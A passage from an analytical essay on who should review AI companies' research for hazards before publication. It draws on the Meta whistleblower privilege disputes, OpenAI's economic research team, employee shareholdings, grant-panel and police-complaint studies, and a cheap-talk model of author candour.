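Lawyers may also exaggerate the risk to the company itself. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied a legal theory that lets American employees sue, in limited circumstances, for being fired without good cause, on the grounds that the employer had made an implied contract with them. The researchers used published court cases in six states to assess the risk to employers, then compared it with the risk described in personnel and law journals. They found a "striking disparity", with the professionals inflating the threat.

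Such exaggeration need not be dishonest. People who specialise in a danger see examples of it every day, and their clients will blame them for a lawsuit they failed to predict. Their services also become more valuable as the danger seems to grow. The comparison is imperfect, because published cases leave out disputes settled quietly, and a journal article is not advice to a particular client. But if lawyers at AI companies have the same tendency, the extra papers they block will mostly be ones that look bad for the company, whether or not they are dangerous.

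Sometimes the legal threat to a company is real and enormous. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta's lawyers had reason to worry about what its researchers wrote down, though what the lawyers did about it is in dispute.

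### Meta's research on young users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave Congress internal evidence that the company's products harmed teenagers' mental health. Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had responded by tightening its control of research. According to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of studies on topics such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

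One of the six, Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, described the system to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) says that researchers on sensitive subjects had an assigned legal partner who had to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. He had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets and found that 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. He says Meta then told him to present the problem as industry-wide. It also removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

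In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) adds that lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures. He says the lawyers told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

Meta denied that its lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since early 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies, and that the number was irrelevant if lawyers had designed the studies to avoid evidence of harm.

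The two sides also disagree about privacy law. Sattizahn says his team in Germany learned of children receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs in virtual reality, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta told the Washington Post that privacy rules require it to delete information from children under 13 if it lacks a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn answers that the researchers had not interviewed the child concerned or recorded identifying details, and that the child's mother had consented.

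Lawyers are useful because they know the law, but this also makes them hard to challenge. If a lawyer gives a legal reason for something that happens to suit the company, a researcher without legal training would find it hard to tell whether she is right.

Meta's studies resemble the study of hiring software in the table. They would have embarrassed the company but probably would not have given anyone a new way to hurt children. If Sattizahn's account is accurate, the lawyers erred in the direction one would expect. The six researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, more evidence than most public complaints about review offer, but Meta disputes what the documents show.

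### How legal privilege can hide a hazard

Some of the evidence about Meta's lawyers came out only after a dispute over attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to seek or give legal advice. The privilege exists because people are more willing to tell a lawyer about a problem if nobody can force the lawyer to repeat it in court.

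When a company is the client, attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not its employees, as the law professor David Levine explains in Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). If the protein team confides in the company's lawyer about an alarming test result, the company decides whether anyone else may hear about the conversation.

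Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the facts they discuss. In May 2026, for example, a federal magistrate judge let Meta withhold its lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck but ordered it to hand over the original slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Emailing the protein team's result to a lawyer would not make the result secret.

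But privilege can keep the result from people who need it. A company can lose privilege over legal advice by sharing it with outsiders, and may then have to disclose related material. If a memo mixes the test result with the lawyer's opinion on liability, the company will hesitate to send it to DNA suppliers or other developers, who can't ask for the result if they don't know it exists.

Lawyers may also discourage people from writing things down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote a business law guide that recommends telling managers and employees "to stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". This is ordinary advice in a lawsuit, but a hazard specialist needs those memos. If a lawyer also persuades the team not to run a test, there will be no result to disclose.

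The company could avoid some of this by putting the result in a technical report without legal advice. It could then warn the DNA suppliers without disclosing the lawyer's opinion.

Courts have disagreed about Meta's claims of privilege. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia considered four documents in which Meta researchers discussed lawyers' advice (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*). In two, the lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

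Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She quoted an old saying that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". Meta's lawyers, she wrote, had instead given advice that could obscure the company's liability. But she found only probable cause, and expressly left open whether Meta had used the advice to commit misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed findings.

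In January 2026, two California courts refused to apply the exception to the same four documents. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, the federal court had sworn statements from employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice to a company on what to study, how to describe its findings and whether to publish them, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

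The District of Columbia's appeals court let Williams's orders stand in July (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). Meta had sought an exceptional remedy that required it to show the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, so the decision was not quite an endorsement.

In August a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a narrower view of privilege than the state court had. She said that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a trial about Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled with the states five days later. None of these rulings had decided how much Meta's lawyers had changed the research.

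The California state court's view matters most for hazard review, because hazard reviewers decide whether to publish a finding and how to describe it. Where courts take that view, a company can more easily keep its reasons for a decision confidential if they come as a lawyer's advice than if a fellow researcher writes them down. Authors who suspect that a company wants lawyers on the committee for this reason may be unfair to the lawyers, but they have some basis for the suspicion.

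### OpenAI's economic research

Researchers can have similar complaints even when no lawyer is reported to be involved. In 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the sources said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm.

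The team's manager was Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. He reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former adviser to Bill Clinton with a reputation for damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An economist on the team might have trusted Chatterji's opinion of a statistical model and still wondered what would happen to the paper when it reached Lehane. A fellow researcher who reports to the head of public affairs may come under the same pressures as a press officer.

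OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he was not against talking about hard subjects, but that because OpenAI was also "an actor in the world", it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. This is a reasonable ambition for a company, but an economist who finds that AI is destroying a certain kind of job probably can't do anything about it except publish the finding. Kwon did not say that findings must wait for solutions, though a nervous employee could take it that way.

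WIRED's sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI stopped sound work or had different priorities from its economists. Either way, the reporting line would have made some of the economists suspicious.

### Outsiders who won scientists' cooperation

Despite these disputes, researchers do sometimes trust people from outside their profession. The management scholar Ruthanne Huising found an example among the safety staff of a large American research university. For *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), she spent two years studying two groups that oversaw the same 71 laboratories. Biosafety officers were responsible for biological materials and health physicists for radioactive ones. The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers.

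When the university reorganised its safety management, scientists complained repeatedly to managers about the biosafety officers but not about the health physicists. The managers used the complaints to take over much of the biosafety officers' work, and left the health physicists largely alone.

The biosafety officers had tried hard to get scientists to accept them as peers. They read *Cell* and *The Lancet* and asked scientists about their research. But they left the routine work to contractors and laboratory staff, and visited mainly for annual inspections and training. One officer gave a graduate student the wrong answer about how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, which was a common sort of problem.

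The health physicists knew that the scientists did not regard them as peers. Scientists called them a "nuisance" and a "pimple on the ass of progress". But the health physicists collected the radioactive waste themselves, delivered supplies and checked each laboratory for contamination at least once every two weeks, so they came to know which laboratories were careless and which were rushing to publish.

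They also did favours for the scientists. At one meeting about moving several laboratories, the scientists spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire expensive contractors to move their chemical and biological materials. The health physicist then offered to have his group move the radioactive materials if the scientists would stop using them two days beforehand. A faculty member thanked him afterwards: "You are the only one who ever sticks up for us."

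When health physicists found a mistake, they usually corrected it on the spot with the person who made it. A biosafety officer who found beer in a laboratory refrigerator went straight to the professor in charge. The health physicists also let people complain about the rules, and Huising thinks this helped keep complaints from reaching managers.

The favours also brought in information. After the health physicists lent a demanding professor their own laboratory, he told one of them things about the department that the health physicist considered invaluable. A hazard reviewer needs the same kind of candour from authors, and the health physicist obtained it without being a fellow scientist. Huising concludes that her findings cast doubt on how much expertise and professional identity matter in winning voluntary compliance.

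Her study covers one university, where the health physicists mostly asked for small things, such as locking a freezer or wiping down a container. They seldom had to tell someone to give up a year's work. Their rules also protected the scientists from radiation, whereas an author gets no such benefit when a reviewer refuses publication. Part of their popularity came from discretion. One of them said that if you fix a problem in the laboratory, "there is no record" and nobody outside hears of it. That may be fine for minor lapses, such as a coffee cup in the wrong bin, but a hazard reviewer who kept a dangerous test result off the record would be failing at the job.

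A company lawyer could copy some of their methods. She could negotiate the protein team's data agreement with the hospital and fill in the export forms, so that the team knew she got things done before she objected to a paper. When she wanted a word changed, she could explain why in person. One biosafety officer did the opposite, spending 90 minutes listing requirements to the manager of a new laboratory, who was left with 19 things to do and no written instructions.

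Being present often is not enough. According to Sattizahn, Meta's lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage, and he and other researchers repeatedly objected to the lawyers' changes. The lawyers were allegedly removing findings, whereas the health physicists had helped the scientists by taking over chores.

A company lawyer also has an obligation that the health physicists did not have. Her client is the company, so she cannot promise to keep an author's secrets from it. If she is friendly, the author might think she is the author's lawyer too. She ought to correct that impression early, even if the author then tells her less.

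Communications staff may find it easier to build goodwill, because authors often want publicity. If a press officer spent an afternoon persuading a journalist to correct a story about a team's last paper, the team will probably listen when she asks for a duller title on the next one.

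## How independent fellow researchers are

A reviewer who gets on well with authors may find it hard to refuse them. Premise 4 of the case for fellow researchers is that a company gains more from acceptance and candour than it loses in independence. Fellow researchers may have ties to the author, the employer or the research field, and a reviewer without one of these ties may still have the others.

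### Ties to the author, the employer and the field

A reviewer is independent of the author if the decision can't help a friend, hurt a rival or earn a favour. The jealous colleague who delayed a competing paper lacked this independence, and so would a researcher who approved everything her former student wrote. Return favours are probably the most common problem inside a company, where a few dozen people might take turns reviewing one another. This can happen without any explicit deal, because a researcher who holds back a colleague's paper knows that the colleague may later review hers.

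A reviewer is independent of their employer if their salary, promotion and shares don't depend on pleasing it. No employee is fully independent by this standard, though a famous researcher with other job offers comes closer than a new recruit.

A lack of independence from the field is harder to notice, because a reviewer can have it without wanting anything from anyone. Machine learning researchers learned much of what they know from papers and code that other people gave away, and their reputations depend on what they have published. Most of them probably believe that publishing is good, and they are usually right. But a reviewer who believes this will start by presuming that a paper should be published, and may also realise that a strict rule for this paper will apply to her own next year. The belief has limits, since most of the researchers asked in the 2019 survey favoured some kind of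 review before publication.

The table lists independence scores for four reviewers on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (full). The scores are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the academic and the hazard specialist work outside the company.

| Reviewer | From the author | From the employer | From the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house colleague | 0: may be a friend or rival, and may need a favour later | 0: salary, promotion and often shares | 1: values publishing, but took a job that limits it |
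| Company lawyer | 2: seldom a friend or rival, but has to keep working with the team | 0: the same ties, plus a professional duty to the company | 3: gains nothing from open publication |
| Academic in the same field | 1: may know, admire or compete with the author | 2: has another employer, but may want the company's grants or a job there | 0: builds a career on publishing |
| Hazard specialist | 3: usually a stranger | 2: has another employer, but may rely on the company for fees or access | 2: has no stake in machine learning, but has a field too |

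Adding up each row would be misleading, because one strong tie is enough to distort a decision. Ties can also conflict. A colleague may want both to help the authors publish and to keep their method from competitors, and there is no reason to expect these two motives to produce the safest decision for the public.

Hazard specialists such as biosecurity experts also have career interests and, like lawyers, are in more demand when a danger seems large, which weakens the case for having fellow researchers judge papers. These specialists will probably err towards refusing papers, while machine learning researchers will probably err towards publishing them.

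### Shares in the company

In 2026 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acquired a very large and public financial stake in the company's success. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November at $83 each. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, the company's filings show that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other share-based pay. The company had roughly 5,300 employees, whose combined stake was about $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*.

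That comes to an average of more than $40 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early employees raise the average considerably. Cameron relays an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below that figure, though almost all of them were still millionaires on paper.

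These holdings tie researchers and lawyers to the company in the same way. An employee with $40 million in shares loses $400,000 if the price falls by 1%. A single decision about a paper's hazards will seldom move the price that much, and larger swings happen for other reasons. The shares fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day to $88.30 at the close of the second. But a scandal, a big lawsuit, or a paper that gave a competitor something valuable could move the price.

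A fellow researcher who owns shares in the company therefore has the same biases as legal and communications staff. She has a financial reason to stop the embarrassing hiring study, but much less of one to stop the hazardous retraining method. If she joined the company before the lawyer did, she may even have more money at stake.

Authors may not find it suspicious that a fellow researcher owns shares in the company, because they own shares too. A team that distrusts a lawyer for protecting the company might overlook the same motive in a colleague.

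Selling the shares would weaken the tie, but employees can't always sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that after the listing, insiders still had to wait to sell billions of shares. Giving the money away helps only partly. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore, but someone planning a large donation would presumably still like it to be larger.

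Choosing a scientist over a lawyer therefore doesn't by itself make a reviewer independent of the company. None of this is evidence that shares have influenced a decision about a paper, at Anthropic or anywhere else.

### What closeness did on medical grant panels

Medical research offers better evidence on how experts' ties to a field affect their judgement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allocates most of its research grants on the advice of committees of working scientists. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that committee members judge applications from their own area both more accurately and more favourably.

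The detailed figures here come from Li's 2013 draft of the paper, which analysed 93,558 applications. Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing close and distant applicants would not have separated favouritism from merit. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who were close to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members, who serve four-year terms, have more influence than temporary ones, but the two groups are equally accomplished as scientists.

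The average chance of funding was about 21%, and each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised it by 0.7 percentage points. Li attributes roughly 0.5 points of the increase to bias. An applicant would have had to improve the application by about a quarter of a standard deviation to gain as much.

The close reviewers also knew more. To measure the quality of applications, including rejected ones, Li counted citations to papers that the applicants published on the same topic around the time of the review. This works because applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research they propose. When an application was one standard deviation better, its chance of funding rose by 1.09 percentage points if a permanent member was close to the applicant, and by 0.67 points if only a temporary member was. A weak application could therefore do worse with a reviewer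 who knew the subject.

Li then estimated that if committees had treated close applicants like everyone else, about 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of the reviewers' knowledge "weakly dominate", or only slightly outweigh, the harm from their bias.

A funder would like to have experts' knowledge without their bias. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li explains that this is hard because a funder can't easily tell experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest".

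Li's draft includes a small mathematical model of the problem. A reviewer sees a sign of an application's quality and advises the committee, which could get a value of *U* by spending the money elsewhere. An impartial reviewer recommends the application if its expected quality is above *U*, while a reviewer who gains a benefit *B* when related work is funded recommends it if its expected quality is above *U* − *B*. If *U* is 6 and *B* is 1, for example, the biased reviewer recommends any application with an expected quality above 5.

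The committee should still follow the reviewer's advice when the bias *B* is small, because the applications the reviewer recommends are better on average than the alternative. Above a certain level of bias this is no longer true, and the committee learns nothing useful from the reviewer and, in the model, funds nothing. A company that learned nothing useful from its hazard reviewers might just as easily publish everything.

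Li's results support in-house reviewers less than they seem to. The NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so the bias that Li measured comes mostly from shared research interests. The results give some support to having academics review strangers' papers, but the NIH rule would have excluded an in-house colleague.

### Experts who were harsher on their own subject

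Another study of medical grants seems to contradict Li. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school and found that experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016).

The competition asked for ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and attracted 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty, only some of whom worked on these diseases. They gave each evaluator 15 randomly chosen proposals, which made 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

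Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. The gap was also large enough to affect who would win. In a simulation that used only the closest experts' scores, proposals moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

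The researchers considered whether the experts were marking down competitors, but the pattern didn't fit self-interest. They think experts notice more about a proposal, and that much of what they notice is flaws.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different kinds of closeness under different conditions. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant's work, and scientists usually cite work they have found useful, so these reviewers were often admirers. The medical school study measured closeness by shared keywords, which two people can have without ever reading each other's papers. Li's reviewers also knew the applicants' names and could argue for them in a meeting, while the medical school's evaluators scored anonymous proposals alone. An expert might give an anonymous proposal a 5 where an outsider would give it a 6, but still argue hard for it after learning that it came from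 someone whose method she uses every day.

Other evidence suggests that names do influence reviewers. Uchida (2025) assigned each of 657 papers submitted to an academic conference to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names. Hiding the names narrowed the gaps in scores between students and other authors, and between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The papers that the blind reviewers favoured were about as good as those the other reviewers favoured, judging by citations and publication five years later.

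A company could hide authors' names from hazard reviewers too, but this probably wouldn't achieve much. An in-house colleague would quickly recognise the project, and a reviewer who didn't know who wrote the paper couldn't ask them about missing tests.

The harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found may not make fellow researchers strict about hazards, because their evaluators were judging whether research would be useful. Suppose a machine learning expert reads the protein team's paper and notices that the method works on only two of the five models the paper covers. She would lower her score if she were refereeing the paper for its science, but if she were reviewing it for hazards, she might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the method is less dangerous than it sounds and let it through.

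Evaluators in the experiment also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, although the researchers couldn't rule out that these proposals were less promising. Their preferred explanation is that people misread ideas that don't fit what they already know. If hazard reviewers do the same, they may underestimate what an unfamiliar method could do, and relying on their scepticism would be dangerous.

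### How police officers judge other police officers

Police departments have long had to decide who should investigate complaints against their officers. An investigator from the police knows the job but may be reluctant to blame a colleague. Like police investigators, hazard reviewers have to be willing to rule against an insider, whereas grant reviewers choose among people who all want money.

Terrill and Ingram (2016), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, studied 5,563 allegations from the public in eight American cities, of which the police departments upheld 10.9%. Internal affairs units, which investigate officers from within the department, handled some complaints, and the officers' own commanders handled others. In three cities, a board of citizens could also review the final decision or hear an appeal. The table combines the figures for cities with the same system.

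| System | Cities | Allegations | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs only | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 1,967 | 11.8% |
| Internal affairs or commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% |
| Internal affairs or commanders, plus citizen review of decisions | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 769 | 18.6% |
| Internal affairs or commanders, with an independent office receiving complaints | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% |
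| Internal affairs or independent investigators | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% |

After adjusting for the type of allegation, Terrill and Ingram found that the odds of upholding a complaint were 78% higher with citizen review than with internal affairs alone. St. Petersburg, which upheld 29.4% of complaints, accounts for much of the raw difference. Knoxville upheld 14.4% and Charlotte-Mecklenburg 13.2%, but they had a larger share of complaints about force and rudeness, which departments seldom uphold. After the adjustment, both had higher odds of upholding a complaint than Columbus.

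Police officers, not the citizen boards, still did the investigating, and they may have been more careful because they knew that outsiders could read the result. In Albuquerque, where outsiders did investigate, the odds of upholding a complaint did not differ significantly from those for internal affairs alone.

The officers' commanders were the most lenient. The odds that they would uphold a complaint were 39% lower than for internal affairs, even though internal affairs investigators belong to the same department. This suggests a personal tie to the accused may matter more than a shared profession. In an AI company, the author's team leader would correspond to the commander, and a researcher from a distant team would correspond to internal affairs. But commanders mostly handled minor complaints, and the study had no direct measure of how serious each one was. Commanders may also have been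 better at recognising baseless complaints.

Not all the evidence favours outside review. Terrill and Ingram cite a 2006 analysis of complaints about police use of force, in which places with civilian review boards upheld 6% and places without them upheld 11%. Cities may have created boards because their police already handled complaints badly, or a board may encourage people to bring weaker complaints. Eight cities are too few to settle the matter, and upholding more complaints doesn't necessarily mean judging them more accurately.

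Police officers' views are relevant to the other half of premise 4, the gain in acceptance. Their unions have long argued that outside oversight would damage morale and trust in the complaints process. De Angelis and Kupchik (2007) surveyed 373 officers in one large department in the western United States for *Citizen oversight, procedural justice, and officer perceptions of the complaint investigation process*. Officers' satisfaction with the complaints system depended more on whether they thought the process was fair and the authorities legitimate than on how their own cases had ended.

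De Angelis and Kupchik report that trust in commanders and internal affairs made police officers more satisfied, but trust in citizen oversight had no significant effect. Their later survey of 648 officers, *Ethnicity, trust, and acceptance of authority among police officers* (2009), found that perceived fairness, morale and rank predicted compliance much better than ethnicity did.

The 2007 survey partly supports both sides. Officers cared whether they could trust the police who handled complaints, which supports premise 2's emphasis on insiders. But the survey also suggests that an organisation might add an outside check without losing much goodwill. It covered only one city's system, so it couldn't compare officers who had faced outside investigators with those who had faced only colleagues. Taken with the eight-city study, it also raises a problem, because trust in commanders made officers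 more satisfied, yet commanders were the investigators least likely to uphold a complaint.

The comparison between police complaints and hazard review is limited. A hazard reviewer has to guess what a stranger might do in the future, whereas a police investigator examines what an officer has already done. Someone who complains about the police can also appeal or go to a newspaper if the department lets the officer off. If a hazard reviewer wrongly clears a paper, the future victims don't know that anyone made a decision about them. That makes insiders' leniency easier to miss in hazard review, and probably more common.

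### Knowing the method and knowing the harm

Skill in machine learning doesn't include knowledge of pathogens or ciphers, so it is doubtful that fellow researchers would judge hazards well even if they were impartial. The argument so far has assumed that they would.

Suppose a paper reports that a neural network can recover the secret key of a well-known cipher, but the version tested scrambles the message five times and the real cipher scrambles it ten times. The title might alarm a machine learning reviewer, who might then recommend holding the paper. A cryptographer would know that researchers often study a cipher by attacking weakened versions of it, and that a successful attack may not threaten the full cipher.

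Suppose a second paper describes a better way to classify electrical signals, with one test set taken from chips in payment cards. A machine learning reviewer would see one more benchmark, but a cryptographer would ask whether the signals reveal the cards' keys. The mistake about the first paper delays its authors by six months, while missing the risk in the second might cost a bank a great deal of money.

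In the medical school experiment, distant evaluators gave higher scores, probably because they noticed fewer problems. Machine learning researchers are distant evaluators on questions about pathogens or ciphers, and if the same pattern holds for hazards, they would tend to miss them. But unfamiliarity can also frighten people, and a reviewer who knows little biology might object to every paper that mentions a virus.

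The gap also limits how far Li's findings apply. Her close reviewers were experts in what they were judging, the scientific merit of work like their own. In the protein case, the fellow researcher is the expert on whether the method works, but judging whether an attacker could use it takes a hazard specialist. An argument that knowledge outweighs bias therefore supports relying on the fellow researcher only to judge whether the method works.

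For some papers, the people who understand the research also understand its hazards. Other researchers who attack machine learning systems were best able to judge the hazard in Carlini's paper on extracting training data. They are also best able to judge a paper on getting around a chatbot's safeguards, except when it comes to how dangerous the chatbot's answers are. A company that publishes mostly this kind of work has a stronger case for letting fellow researchers judge it than one that publishes protein-design tools.

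Fellow researchers could ask for help when a paper goes beyond what they know, but only if they notice that it does. The drug-discovery researchers failed to notice this for years, and the payment-card paper gives fellow researchers little reason to notice it.

### What premise 4 would need

Premise 4 holds only if a fellow researcher's knowledge improves decisions about hazard. The NIH results make it plausible that knowledge can outweigh bias, but they concern scientific merit rather than hazard and show only a small net benefit. A company would need reviewers who understand both the danger and the method, which would often rule out the colleague the authors would have chosen.

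The bias also has to be small, and the company needs some idea of its size and direction. The company could exclude an author's coauthors, close colleagues and advisers from reviewing, as the NIH does, and could also exclude direct rivals. That would remove many of the reviewers' ties to the author. But if the company uses its own staff, the reviewers will still draw a salary from it and may own its shares, and any machine learning researcher it chooses will have a stake in the field.

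Premise 4 would have to hold for the worst mistakes as well as on average. Li could add up citations across thousands of grants, where one bad decision makes little difference to the total. Suppose a friendly panel improves 99 papers by suggesting sensible cuts that a stricter panel would have missed, but clears one that helps someone make a toxin. Its average performance might look excellent, yet the company and the public would still have been better off with the stricter panel.

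Finally, the gains in premise 4 favor fellow researchers only if a more independent reviewer couldn't also obtain them. If authors would accept a fair refusal from an outsider almost as readily, the company gains little by giving up independence. The police survey weakly suggests that they might, but it measured officers' satisfaction, and a satisfied officer may still tell investigators as little as possible. The case for fellow researchers is stronger if authors tell them about dangers they would hide from anyone else.

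## A model of the trade-off between candour and independence

Authors usually know more about the hazards of their paper than any reviewer does. The protein-design team, for example, could keep its alarming test result to itself. Premise 3 is that authors are more candid with a reviewer they accept. Economists have long studied a version of this problem, mostly in companies. Their models help show when a decision-maker learns more by being sympathetic, and the drawbacks of that sympathy. The people in these models care only about results, so trust and fairness play no part.

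### Friendly boards

A company's board of directors monitors and advises the chief executive. For both jobs, the directors rely on information that comes largely from the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) analyses the problem this creates.

In the model, shareholders first elect a board, choosing how independent it will be. The chief executive then learns which projects are open to the company and decides whether to tell the directors. Directors who know the options give better advice, but they also have more to gain by imposing their own choice, so they interfere more often. The chief executive wants the advice but dislikes losing control.

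In the model, the chief executive tells the board everything if its independence is below a certain level, and nothing if it is above. Shareholders may therefore do best with a board that is a little too friendly. But some chief executives value control so much that they would confide only in a very passive board, and shareholders may then prefer an independent board that knows less. If directors have little chance of learning the facts for themselves, however, shareholders always choose a board friendly enough for the chief executive to confide in.

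An author deciding whether to mention a bad test result must similarly weigh the help a reviewer might give against the risk of a refusal, so the help has to be useful. A fellow researcher can tell the protein team which two paragraphs to cut, while a lawyer who can only approve or refuse the paper can help less. Some of the candour that premise 3 attributes to acceptance may instead be a response to useful advice.

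Adams and Ferreira also consider companies with two boards, as in Germany, and treat one as the adviser and the other as the monitor. The chief executive can then speak freely to the adviser. An AI company could likewise give authors an adviser who has no say over publication. The public would benefit if the authors took the advice. But if the adviser told the people who decide on publication what authors had said, authors would soon treat the adviser as one of the reviewers.

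A friendly board and a friendly hazard reviewer have different aims. The board's directors want the same project as the shareholders but are reluctant to overrule the chief executive. A fellow researcher reviewing a paper may want more published than is good for the public. The chief executive in the model also has only two options, to tell the board or keep quiet, whereas an author can mention a danger but play it down.

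### Advice that nobody can check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed person who advises someone with different aims. Economists call this kind of advice "cheap talk", because it costs nothing to give and the listener can't verify it. Applied to hazard review, a simple version has these parts:

- A paper's hazard, *m*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the author knows it.
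- The reviewer chooses a level of restriction, *y*. At 0 the company publishes everything, and at 1 it publishes nothing.
- The public's loss is (*y* − *m*)², so too much restriction is as costly as too little, and large errors are much worse than small ones.
- The author wants the restriction to be lower than *m* by an amount *b*.
- The reviewer leans the author's way by an amount *r*, and so aims for *m* − *r*. A reviewer who wants more restriction than the hazard warrants has a negative *r*.

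The gap between them is *g* = |*b* − *r*|. Both know how large it is.

With *b* = 0.2, an author whose paper has a hazard of 0.9 still wants a restriction of 0.7. Suppose the reviewer is neutral (*r* = 0) and asks for the exact hazard. If the reviewer believed the answer, the author would report 0.2 less than the true hazard. The reviewer would expect this and add 0.2 back, so the author would subtract more, and soon the reported number would be meaningless.

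The author can still credibly give a vaguer answer, in this example whether the hazard is above or below 0.9. The reviewer responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.95 for "above" and 0.45 for "below". An author whose paper has a hazard of 0.95 wants a restriction of 0.75, which is closer to 0.95 than to 0.45, and so truthfully answers "above". An author with a hazard of 0.8 wants 0.6 and truthfully answers "below". No author gains by lying, but the reviewer has to treat all papers below 0.9 the same, whether they are harmless or rather dangerous.

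An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. When the gap is above 0, the best equilibrium has *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*g* is below 1. The public's average loss is then

1/(12*N*²) + *g*²(*N*² − 1)/3 + *r*².

The first two terms are the loss from what the reviewer doesn't find out, and *r*² is the loss from the reviewer's lean. When the gap is 0, the author can tell the reviewer everything, and the loss is just *r*². Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive that a second message is possible only when the gap is below 1/4, a third only below 1/12 and a fourth only below 1/24. When the gap is above 1/4, the reviewer learns nothing from the author's advice.

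In the example, *N* is 2 and the loss is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061. The table gives the loss for other reviewers when the author's bias is mild (*b* = 0.2) and when it is strong (*b* = 0.4). The values of *b* and *r* are invented for illustration.

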